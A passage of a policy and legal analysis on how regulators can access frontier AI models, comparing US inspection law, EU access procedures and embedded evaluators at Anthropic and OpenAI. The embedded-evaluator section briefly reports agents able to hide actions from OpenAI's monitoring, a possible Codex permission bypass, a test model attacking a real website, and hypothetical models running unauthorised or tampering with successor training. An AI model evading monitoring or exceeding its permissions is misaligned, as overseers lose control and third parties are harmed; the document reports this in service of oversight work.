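| API first, deeper access as a last resort | CCIA Europe | No order of preference, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
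| A right to object to experts | CCIA Europe | Providers may submit "reasoned observations" |
| Oral hearing and arbiter for preliminary findings | BSA | Written observations only |
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe | At least 21 days |

Providers' new right to comment on experts is weaker than it looks. Under the European Commission's final text, the Commission may dismiss an expert if a provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. Article 3 does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers those observations, so an expert with a conflict of interest could keep working and gathering information until the Commission decides.

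### How an American inspector gets in

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied it to routine safety inspections in two cases. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant for turning away housing inspectors who had no warrant. In *See v. Seattle*, a warehouse owner had refused to admit a fire inspector. The Court held that both men could insist on a warrant. But inspectors who check every building in a district cannot say in advance which ones break the rules, so the Court made these warrants easier to obtain than warrants in criminal cases.

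The U.S. Supreme Court case *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) shows how this works for a business. In September 1975 an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a warrant. He did not, so Barlow refused to let him into the employees' area. The government obtained a court order three months later, but Barlow refused again and sued. The Supreme Court ruled for him in May 1978 by five votes to three.

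An inspection under the resulting rule has four steps:

1. The inspector asks to enter, and most owners agree.
2. If the owner refuses, the inspector leaves and reports the refusal. The owner pays no penalty for insisting on a warrant.
3. The agency applies to a judge. It does not need evidence of a violation. It can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect.
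4. The judge issues a warrant that sets out what the inspector may examine, and the inspector returns. An owner who still refuses risks punishment for contempt of court.

The judge's review is fairly light. It protects owners from inspectors who single them out unfairly or go beyond their task. Justice Stevens, in dissent, objected to a warrant that required so little proof and would have allowed reasonable routine inspections without a warrant.

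The bigger problem for an AI developer is that the judge usually considers why the agency chose the business and what it wants to see, not whether the inspector's laptop is secure. A developer that accepted the inspection but worried about the security of the access channel would have to argue that an insecure inspection is unreasonable. A judge might well agree and attach conditions, but the cases about warehouses and workshops offer little guidance on which conditions to set.

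In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle to demands for business records. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down this part of the ordinance by five votes to four because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

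The opportunity for review can be modest. A police officer can fill in a subpoena, a written demand for records, without any evidence of wrongdoing, and an owner who objects can ask an administrative law judge to cancel it. The Court expected few owners to object and noted that federal agencies already had about 335 powers to issue such subpoenas. The city attorney called the ruling narrow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015), but the law the Court struck down closely resembles one that would fine an AI developer for withholding its test logs without first giving it a chance to seek review.

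### Would frontier AI count as closely regulated?

The Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. By 2015 it had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It added junkyards in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Whether frontier AI counts as closely regulated would matter for a law such as the FRONTIER Act, but not for the Commission, because the Fourth Amendment does not bind European institutions.

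The best argument for including AI among the closely regulated industries is that it is dangerous. In *Patel* the Court distinguished hotels from the four industries on that list because nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". AI developers test their own models for the ability to help make biological weapons, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. It would be odd to treat that as less hazardous than running a junkyard, which is one of the four. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Court observed that a rule based only on the length of regulation would exempt new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, so the AI industry's youth does not settle the matter.

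But the Court has also relied on the idea that people who enter these industries know they will be closely regulated. Someone who opens a gun shop needs a federal licence and can expect inspectors. A company can train a frontier model without a federal licence, and CAISI tests models only by agreement. General business rules do not make AI developers closely regulated either, since the Court in *Patel* gave no weight to the licensing, tax and hygiene rules that hotels share with many other businesses. It also remarked that Los Angeles was wise not to claim that the inspection ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. Congress would therefore probably need to do more than pass an inspection clause. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, thought that *Patel* appeared to narrow the exception in general.

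Even in a closely regulated industry, an inspection without a warrant must pass three tests from *Burger*. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, it must need to inspect without a warrant, and the law must make inspections regular and predictable enough to limit the inspectors' discretion. The government would easily show a substantial interest in frontier AI. It would also have a stronger argument for surprise inspections than Los Angeles had, because an officer can prevent changes to a hotel register by standing next to it, but an engineer can change a network rule from anywhere.

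The FRONTIER Act might have more trouble with predictability. Its yearly audit looks regular, and the Court has approved mine inspections at least four times a year. But verifiers who can see unredacted material at any time look more like the police in Los Angeles, who could have searched the same hotel ten times a day. The government might not succeed in arguing that the verifiers are private organisations, because in 1989 the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

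Under current law, frontier AI probably falls outside the exception, but a federal licensing system with scheduled inspections could bring it inside. Congress could still give developers a hearing before access, as it did for mine operators. If a mine operator turns an inspector away, the government has to ask a federal court for an order, even though it needs no warrant.

### The fight over trading algorithms

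American regulators have already had a similar dispute over software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures markets, where computer programs do much of the trading. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share and futures prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. After several such disturbances, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading in November 2015. It would have required trading firms to keep the source code of their algorithms, with a history of changes, and open it to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department. The CFTC wanted to be able to reconstruct what a program had done.

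The CFTC could already issue subpoenas for source code, but it cannot enforce them itself. If a firm refuses, the agency has to go to a federal court, where the firm can argue that the demand is irrelevant or too broad before handing anything over. The 2015 proposal would have bypassed this step by treating source code like ordinary business records, which inspectors can read on request.

Traders objected that the code contained their strategies. A competitor who read it could copy a strategy or trade against it, and a criminal could look for faults to exploit. Traders also doubted that the U.S. government could keep the code safe. A few months earlier, it had disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then the only Republican among the three commissioners, took up both objections.

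The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016. Its staff would have needed a subpoena or a "special call", a demand the commissioners had approved by vote. The agency also described safer ways to read the code, such as visiting the firm's offices or using a computer with no network connection. Firms would have had to keep old code for five years.

This made the access channel safer, but Giancarlo voted against the revision because a special call still avoided the courts. The commissioners who wanted the code would also approve the request for it. A firm could resist a subpoena and wait for a judge, but defying a special call would immediately break the rule. AI developers face much the same problem in Europe, where the Commission both orders access and decides whether to extend the deadline.

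Giancarlo became the agency's chairman in 2017, and the rule made no further progress. In June 2020, under his successor Heath Tarbert, the CFTC withdrew both versions and instead proposed a short set of principles requiring exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading. The principles did not mention source code, which the agency can still obtain by subpoena.

The traders won because the agency's leadership changed, and no court ever decided whether the original rule was lawful. The duty to keep old versions of the code disappeared with the rest of the proposal. That hurt investigators, because even a regulator that always goes to court first needs those versions to still exist when it wins. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the CFTC mainly wanted to explain disturbances that had already happened. A regulator that wants to find a dangerous ability before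 a model's release has much less time for a court case.

### Time to hide the evidence

A company that can refuse an inspector has time to fix or hide problems before the inspection. OSHA raised this objection in *Barlow's*, arguing that an owner could correct or disguise many safety violations while the inspector got a warrant. Los Angeles said in *Patel* that hotels would falsify their registers. The Court rejected the objection both times because it thought the authorities could protect the evidence in other ways.

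One way is a surprise warrant, which the agency gets from a judge before the business knows about the inspection and the inspector brings to the site. OSHA later made this its preferred method when it has to compel entry. A surprise warrant would suit a search for a faulty network rule. A neutral judge still reviews the request, but the developer loses much of what it hopes to gain from that review because the judge hears only the regulator. The developer would have no chance to explain why the inspector's device was unsafe before the inspector connected it.

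The other way is to preserve the evidence while the two sides argue. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. Justice Scalia found it baffling that police might seize something they could not yet search. The majority replied that the Court's earlier cases allowed this, including one in which it said police may hold a mobile phone while they seek a warrant to read it. This distinction is useful for AI because securing a log on the developer's own machines exposes far less than reading it or taking it away.

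A judge could order the developer to save a complete copy of the sandbox, including its network rules and logs, and keep it under the developer's own control. The developer would also give the court a cryptographic hash of the copy, which is a short string calculated from the data. Altering the copy would almost certainly change the hash. The hash does not reveal the contents, so it would be useless to a thief. With the copy saved, the developer could repair the live system without destroying evidence of the fault. An order to leave everything as it was would prevent that repair.

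The hash would prove only that the developer had not altered the copy since making it, not that the developer had copied the right machines or that nobody had deleted logs beforehand. The threat of punishment helps, since destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, but a standing duty to keep records would help more. *Patel* left intact the requirement that hotels keep their registers for 90 days, and a similar rule for test logs would limit what a developer could lawfully delete before the first request arrived.

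With these protections, a review-first procedure might lose less evidence than the EU's current access-first procedure. Neither Article 92 of the AI Act nor Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation expressly provides for an order to preserve a test environment. An immediate preservation order would protect the evidence between the Commission's first questions and its access decision, whether or not the developer later had a right to refuse.

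## European procedures that pause access while a dispute is decided

Developers cannot refuse an order for access to an AI model, but EU law lets companies withhold some other kinds of material until a dispute over them is decided. These procedures cover lawyers' letters, employees' private emails, platform data for researchers, and trade secrets. Each applies only to the disputed items, so an investigation can usually continue with the rest.

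### The sealed envelope

The oldest procedure protects letters between a company and its lawyers. In 1979 Commission inspectors investigating the zinc trade asked AM & S Europe, a British producer, for documents that the company considered confidential legal advice. The Court of Justice ruled in *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982) that a company may withhold such letters if it sought the advice for its own defence from an independent lawyer. The company must give the inspectors enough information to support its claim, but it need not reveal the letters' contents.

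Until a dispute was decided, a company that kept the disputed document could destroy it, and inspectors who took it could read it. In February 2003, inspectors visiting Akzo Nobel's subsidiary Akcros near Manchester took copies of a disputed memorandum to Brussels in a sealed envelope. But they put some emails between a manager and the company's in-house lawyer straight into the file.

The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, set out the proper procedure in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2007):

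1. The company makes its claim during the inspection and explains who wrote the document, for whom and why. It can refuse the inspectors even a quick glance if a glance would reveal the contents.
2. If the inspectors are not convinced, they can seal a copy in an envelope and take it away.
3. If the Commission still rejects the claim, it must do so in a formal decision that the company can challenge.
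4. The Commission must leave the envelope shut until the time for going to court has run out, which takes two months and ten days.
5. A company that sues must also apply for interim relief, because its action alone does not keep the envelope shut.

Since 2011, a company has also been able to take its claim to the hearing officer, a Commission official who oversees the fairness of competition cases and is not on the investigating team. The hearing officer can read the document only if the company agrees, and then makes a recommendation. The Commission decides, and the courts can review its decision.

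The General Court found that the inspectors had broken the rules in Akzo's case, but it upheld the Commission's decision because none of the documents qualified for protection. In 2010 the Court of Justice confirmed that in-house lawyers are not independent enough for their communications with the company to be protected. A company that makes plainly unfounded claims for protection to gain time risks a fine.

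An earlier stage of the Akzo dispute is more worrying for an AI developer. In 2003 the president of the Court of First Instance ordered that the envelope stay shut until judgment, because the Commission could not unlearn what it read. The president of the Court of Justice overturned this order in 2004. He accepted that reading the memorandum might harm professional secrecy, but he did not think this alone made the case urgent. His reason, as in *Hoechst*, was that the Commission could not use the document if Akzo won.

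### The data room in the Meta case

In 2020 the president of the General Court took a different view of reading, but only for one kind of document. The Commission was investigating how Facebook used data, and in May it ordered Facebook Ireland, now Meta Platforms Ireland, to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms, under threat of a penalty of €8 million a day. It had already narrowed its request after the company complained. According to Alessi's *Overview of the Meta v. Commission Case Before the Court* (2026), it cut the number of people whose files it wanted from 58 to three.

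The search terms still included everyday phrases such as "for free" and "not good for us". They matched 729,417 documents, which the company said included employees' letters to doctors, family wills and autopsy reports. On 15 July Facebook asked the General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it while the case was pending. The court's president provisionally suspended it nine days later. Facebook then agreed to hand over 645,459 documents, which left about 11.5 percent in dispute.

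The General Court of the European Union's *Order of the President of the General Court* (October 2020) treated company secrets and sensitive personal data differently. The president saw no irreparable harm in showing confidential business documents to the Commission, because its officials have a duty of secrecy and would not pass them to competitors. Disclosing sensitive personal data could cause such harm, because the harm came from more people knowing it, and annulling the Commission's decision requiring disclosure could not make an official forget what they had read. The president therefore suspended that decision for documents that contained such data and were unrelated to Facebook's business, until the Commission set up a virtual data room.

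Facebook identified the sensitive documents and sent them to the Commission on a separate electronic medium. As few investigators as possible could then view them in the data room, with an equal number of Facebook's lawyers present in person or online. The lawyers could comment before the investigators put any document on the file. If they objected to a document, it stayed off the file while they explained why. If the two sides still disagreed, Facebook could ask a director in the Commission's competition department to decide. The order set no deadlines for any of these steps.

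The Commission had offered a data room on the day of its original decision, so the order mostly made a voluntary safeguard compulsory. Facebook had asked for its outside lawyers to decide which documents were irrelevant, or at least to run the data room. The president did not let a company's lawyers select the documents, because they might leave out something useful and the Commission could never check. Facebook did not get a neutral decision-maker either, since the director who settled disputes worked for the investigating department.

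In the main judgment, *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court of the European Union ruled against Meta. As Alessi explains, the Commission only needed to reasonably suppose that a search term would help its investigation and did not have to justify each term separately. The court also found that the data room protected privacy adequately. Meta appealed, and one of its arguments, published on EUR-Lex, was that the Commission should have offered safeguards equivalent to those in an inspection.

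The appeal may well fail. Athanasios Rantos, the advocate general advising the judges, recommended dismissing it and a parallel appeal about Facebook Marketplace, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). The judges usually follow such advice and were due to rule within months, according to Foo's *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands* (2026). The Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) lists no ruling on Meta. Despite the dispute, the Commission finished its work on Marketplace and fined Meta €798 million in November 2024.

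The 2020 order would discourage a developer that wanted to withhold attack code or training methods, because a judge would probably treat them as company secrets that only officials would see. But the General Court of the European Union considered only lawful routes by which the documents might reach outsiders, such as requests for access to the file and lawsuits in the United States, not theft. A developer with evidence of a weakness in the Commission's systems could argue that a duty of secrecy does not protect the material from hackers.

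The order might also help a developer that can show harm only to others, although applicants must normally show harm to themselves. The president relaxed this rule because the Commission had ordered Facebook by name to search for other people's data and hand it over or face a daily penalty. A developer ordered to connect an outsider to a helpful-only model could argue that the Commission was likewise forcing it to put others at risk. No court has tested this argument, and the president also relied on the law's special protection for sensitive personal data.

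A developer could also sue for damages after a leak, and a recent judgment makes this easier. In 2015 the press obtained a confidential report by the EU's anti-fraud office on International Management Group, an organisation set up for the reconstruction of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Commission never found the source. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in July 2026 that the organisation need not prove that the leak came from the Commission, which is better placed to find out, and that any remaining doubt counts against the Commission. The case concerned a report with damaging allegations, so the courts might not extend the rule to an AI model. If they did, the rule could weaken a developer's request to pause access, because EU judges rarely treat harm as irreparable when money can compensate for it.

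### Platform data for researchers

The Digital Services Act has a procedure specifically for security objections. Article 40(4) lets approved academic researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study the risks these services pose. Very large services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base. If the Coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.

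Under Article 40(5), the platform has 15 days to ask the Coordinator to amend the request. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Under Article 40(6), it must also propose at least one other way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the research equally well. The Coordinator then has 15 days to decide, and it sets a new deadline if it amends the request.

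This procedure covers only requests on behalf of vetted researchers, not those the Coordinator or the Commission makes for its own supervision. Under Article 40(1) to (3), these regulators must take account of security and trade secrets when they use the data, but the platform has no right to ask for an amendment first. This difference suggests that the EU trusts researchers with the data less than it trusts regulators.

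The duty to propose an alternative is the most useful part of the procedure. A platform that says an interface is unsafe has to describe a safer one, which makes it harder to use security as an excuse for sharing nothing and lets the Coordinator compare two concrete methods. The procedure's weakness is that the Coordinator approved the original request and so reviews its own decision, though it has less at stake than a regulator investigating the platform.

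### Refusals under the Data Act

The Data Act of 2023 goes further and lets a company decline a request from a public body. Public bodies, including the Commission, can demand data from companies if they have an exceptional need for it, for example during a flood or an epidemic. Under Article 18, the company has five working days to decline or ask for changes in a public emergency, and 30 working days in other cases. It has three possible grounds:

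- It does not control the data.
- Another public body has already requested the data for the same purpose and has not reported erasing it.
- The request does not meet the Act's conditions, which include proportionality and a commitment to protect trade secrets.

If the two sides cannot agree on a modified request, the matter goes to the competent authority of the member state where the company is established. The public body receives none of the disputed data in the meantime. Article 18 sets no deadline for the authority's decision, even though the procedure is meant partly for emergencies. A company cannot object solely because a connection is insecure, but it could argue that the body has not committed to protecting trade secrets adequately. The chapter also excludes public bodies investigating offences, so it would not cover a regulator that suspected a developer of breaking the law.

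Article 4(8) covers private requests, such as a tractor owner asking for the data the tractor generates. In exceptional cases, the company holding the data can refuse if it shows that revealing its trade secrets would be highly likely to cause it serious economic damage, even with the protections the owner has put in place. It must give written reasons based on objective facts, such as how confidential the data are and whether courts outside the EU would enforce its rights. It must also notify the competent authority.

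The refusal then stands until the owner challenges it. The owner can either agree with the company to use a dispute settlement body or complain to the competent authority, which decides whether sharing should begin and on what conditions. Under the Act, the company and the authority must act without undue delay, but neither has a fixed deadline.

Both articles have applied in this form since September 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting public bodies' demands to emergencies. It also proposed a new ground for withholding trade secrets when they could reach countries with weaker protection. These changes may since have become law.

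### A week's notice before the Commission passes a secret on

The Implementing Regulation for AI models also provides for a short pause, but only after the Commission has obtained the material. A developer facing a fine can ask to see the Commission's file, which may contain secrets from others, such as the cloud company that hosts the model. If the Commission decides that it may disclose information the owner claims is confidential, it must tell the owner, who has one week to object under Article 9(6). If the owner objects, the Commission can disclose the information only by adopting a reasoned decision, notifying the owner of it, and waiting at least another week.

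The second week gives the owner time to ask the General Court for interim relief. The idea goes back to a 1986 case in which the Commission had given a complainant confidential documents from AKZO Chemie, another company in the Akzo group. The Court of Justice held that the Commission should first have given AKZO Chemie a chance to go to court to prevent the disclosure.

Article 8 of the Regulation also lets only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the unredacted file. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can withhold a document even from them, if the harm to the company that supplied it would outweigh the document's value to the defence.

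A developer has no comparable right to object before the Commission's evaluator first connects to its model, although a cloud company can object before a developer's lawyer reads its contract. Article 2 requires the developer to provide access within the time limit, and the Commission does not have to announce a draft order, invite objections or give a reasoned reply to them. Article 9(6) does not cover all the results of an evaluation, because Article 9 is about information obtained for formal proceedings and the Commission can evaluate a model before it opens any.

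A thief could target model weights or a live connection as soon as the Commission has access, but the drafters seem to have assumed that a secret is at risk only when it leaves the Commission.

### Which steps would work for a model

The procedure for platform data would be the easiest to adopt. If the AI Office ordered a continuous feed of logs from a test environment and the developer considered the connection unsafe, the developer would have 15 days to propose something equally useful, such as a daily transfer of files or a terminal at its offices. The AI Office would then have 15 days to choose. The Commission would not need a new law, because Article 2(1) lets it set the conditions and time limit in each access decision, which could include a period for counterproposals.

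The amendment procedure assumes that some acceptable method of access exists, so it would not settle a dispute in which the developer objected to any access at all, for example to its weights. Because the exchange could take 30 days, an order to preserve the test environment would also have to come first.

Article 9(6) could supply a minimum delay. The developer would have a week to object to an access decision, and the Commission would have to answer the security objection in writing and wait another week before connecting. The developer could then show the president of the General Court which risk the Commission had dismissed and why. The delay would help only before the connection begins. A document is disclosed only once, but an evaluation may last for weeks, and someone may discover a flaw in the evaluators' software partway through, so the developer would also need a right to interrupt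 the connection.

A data room would suit test logs and reports of successful attacks, because investigators could read them under supervision and take away only what they needed. But Facebook had to send its sensitive documents to the Commission before anyone viewed them. Doing the same with a developer's files would create a second copy that could be stolen, so the developer would need to host the data room on its own computers. Even then, a data room would be poorly suited to testing a model, because evaluators may send the model thousands of prompts, and lawyers watching them would learn what the regulator was looking for.

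The sealed envelope would be dangerous for model weights if the Commission held the copy, because a seal keeps officials from examining the material but does not prevent theft. A seal makes more sense if the material stays with the developer. For example, the developer could keep a saved copy of a sandbox while a court keeps its hash. The rules for deciding disputes would be harder to transfer, because an official can often judge a claim of legal privilege from a letter's author, recipient and date, but has to examine the technology to judge whether a connection is secure. Sealing a model would also stop its evaluation completely, because the Commission cannot evaluate a model without running it.

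Following the Data Act would mean that someone other than the body that wants the data decides the dispute. National authorities could not do this for AI models, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise the companies that provide them, and a national authority cannot overrule the Commission. A hearing officer like the one in competition cases would be more realistic. The Commission created that post by its own decision and could probably do the same for AI, with technical staff to examine security claims. The officer would be somewhat separate from the investigators, but would still work for the Commission and would only make recommendations. Developers would therefore not get the neutral body that a true review-first procedure requires.

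Article 4(8) would be the hardest to justify against a regulator. If a developer's refusal stood until someone overturned it, the Commission would have to bring a case every time a company objected. The test is also wrong for the most serious risks because it counts only economic damage to the company, not harm to outsiders. Its standard of proof would be worth copying, though. A developer that must identify the specific data, describe the danger in writing and support the claim with objective facts will find it harder to use security as a general excuse.

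| Procedure | Who may object, and why | Time to object | Who decides | What the other side sees meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed envelope | An inspected company, to protect advice from an independent lawyer | During the inspection; then two months and ten days to go to court | The Commission, then the EU courts | The author, recipient and purpose of the document, and all undisputed papers |
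| Data room (2020 order) | Facebook, to protect sensitive personal data unrelated to its business | No fixed time | A director in the Commission's competition department | The disputed documents, under supervision; they stay off the file |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(5) and (6) | A very large platform or search engine, because it lacks the data or because access would endanger security or confidential information | 15 days, then 15 days for the decision | The national Digital Services Coordinator | Researchers normally see none of the disputed data; the regulator's own powers are unaffected |
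| Data Act, Article 18 | A company asked for data by a public body, because it lacks control of the data, has had a similar request or considers the request defective | 5 working days in an emergency, otherwise 30 | The competent national authority, if the two sides cannot agree | None of the disputed data |
| Data Act, Article 4(8) | A company holding trade secrets, because disclosure would be highly likely to cause it serious economic damage | Without undue delay | The competent national authority, or a dispute settlement body if both sides agree | None of the disputed data |
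| Implementing Regulation, Article 9(6) | Anyone whose confidential information is in the file | One week, then at least one week before disclosure | The Commission, then the EU courts | The Commission already has everything; the recipient must wait |
| First access to an AI model | No right to object before access | None | The Commission, then the EU courts | Everything the access decision covers, from the deadline onwards |

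## Evaluators working inside the developer

A developer that fears an inspector's connection can bring the inspector to the system instead of asking someone to block the connection. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, usually on the developer's own equipment, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in the autumn of 2026. Both did so voluntarily, and the evaluators work for private organisations, so the arrangements give regulators no access. But governments have put their own inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks for decades, with mixed results.

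### Why bring people to the system

The security argument for having evaluators work on the developer's machines is that nobody has to send a copy of the weights to a second site or open a lasting connection into the sandbox. OpenAI tried a strict version of this from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each group sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises, so a thief who broke into METR's own office would have found little of value.

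Outside test systems also have faults that the developer cannot see. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that Irregular ran on an OpenAI model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. The practice target's made-up name matched that of a real website, and the model attacked that site. Developers make such mistakes too, as the Hugging Face breach showed, but in-house testing leaves one environment to secure instead of two.

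Embedded evaluators can also see how a company works. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood read OpenAI's internal code and documents and spoke to some of its technical staff. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a model would probably have missed both. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

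The fullest argument for going further is *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. The paper argues that outsiders have usually tested a model just before its release, when it may already have done harm inside the company. A model in internal use could start running without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. Evaluation awareness makes these late tests even less reliable. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

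Apollo therefore wants the same access as an employee, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even those the developer would prefer to hide. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being shut down. He says only the training data can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a shutdown test.

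These arguments show that evaluators should arrive early and see more than the model. They don't quite show that evaluators need all the access an employee has, since a developer could hand over specified records instead. The best reason for open-ended access is that an outsider cannot ask for a record without knowing it exists. An employee comes across such records by reading internal messages and talking to colleagues.

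### Anthropic and METR

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September 2026. He proposed that each frontier company give an outside team continuing, employee-like access so that it could check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work.

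METR sent six evaluators to work inside Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will consider sharing it when an assessment really needs it. METR's other staff cannot see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

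Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can complain publicly about a removal without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to removals they can dispute. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

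Anthropic has also hired the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and try to make them misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR covers its own costs. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says that in the long term the money should come from a shared fund or from governments.

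### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of Amodei's essay that his company would do the same, also promising "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training.

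Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their training or oversight. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will choose its own priorities within that run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work.

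The terms for Apollo are public in most detail, partly through Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They are noticeably tighter than METR's terms at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
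| What the company keeps back | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Whatever is technically infeasible to share, or would endanger security or intellectual property |
| Staff | Encouraged to share information with METR | OpenAI approves who may talk; Apollo can suggest people |
| Publication | No veto; narrow removals that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, though not just because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

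If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These points are reasonable for a first trial, but assessors who need permission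 to talk to most employees do not have what most people understand by employee-like access.

OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic describes the relevant promise as a commitment to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies that promise, as Mowshowitz accepts, but falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord but not the pledge.

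### What the public gets to read

Over a few months, developers have loosened their control over what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received a short summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared exposing trade secrets. The newer agreements with METR and Apollo at least let evaluators explain what is missing from the published text.

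Anthropic had arranged a separate METR review earlier in the year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still list the important evidence it was unable to discuss.

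Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought the removed details would show competitors how to go faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lost almost nothing important to its conclusions. The reports' subjects probably explain much of the difference. The spring report covered the risk that agents inside the companies might misbehave, while the autumn report covered the methods that competitors would most like to copy.

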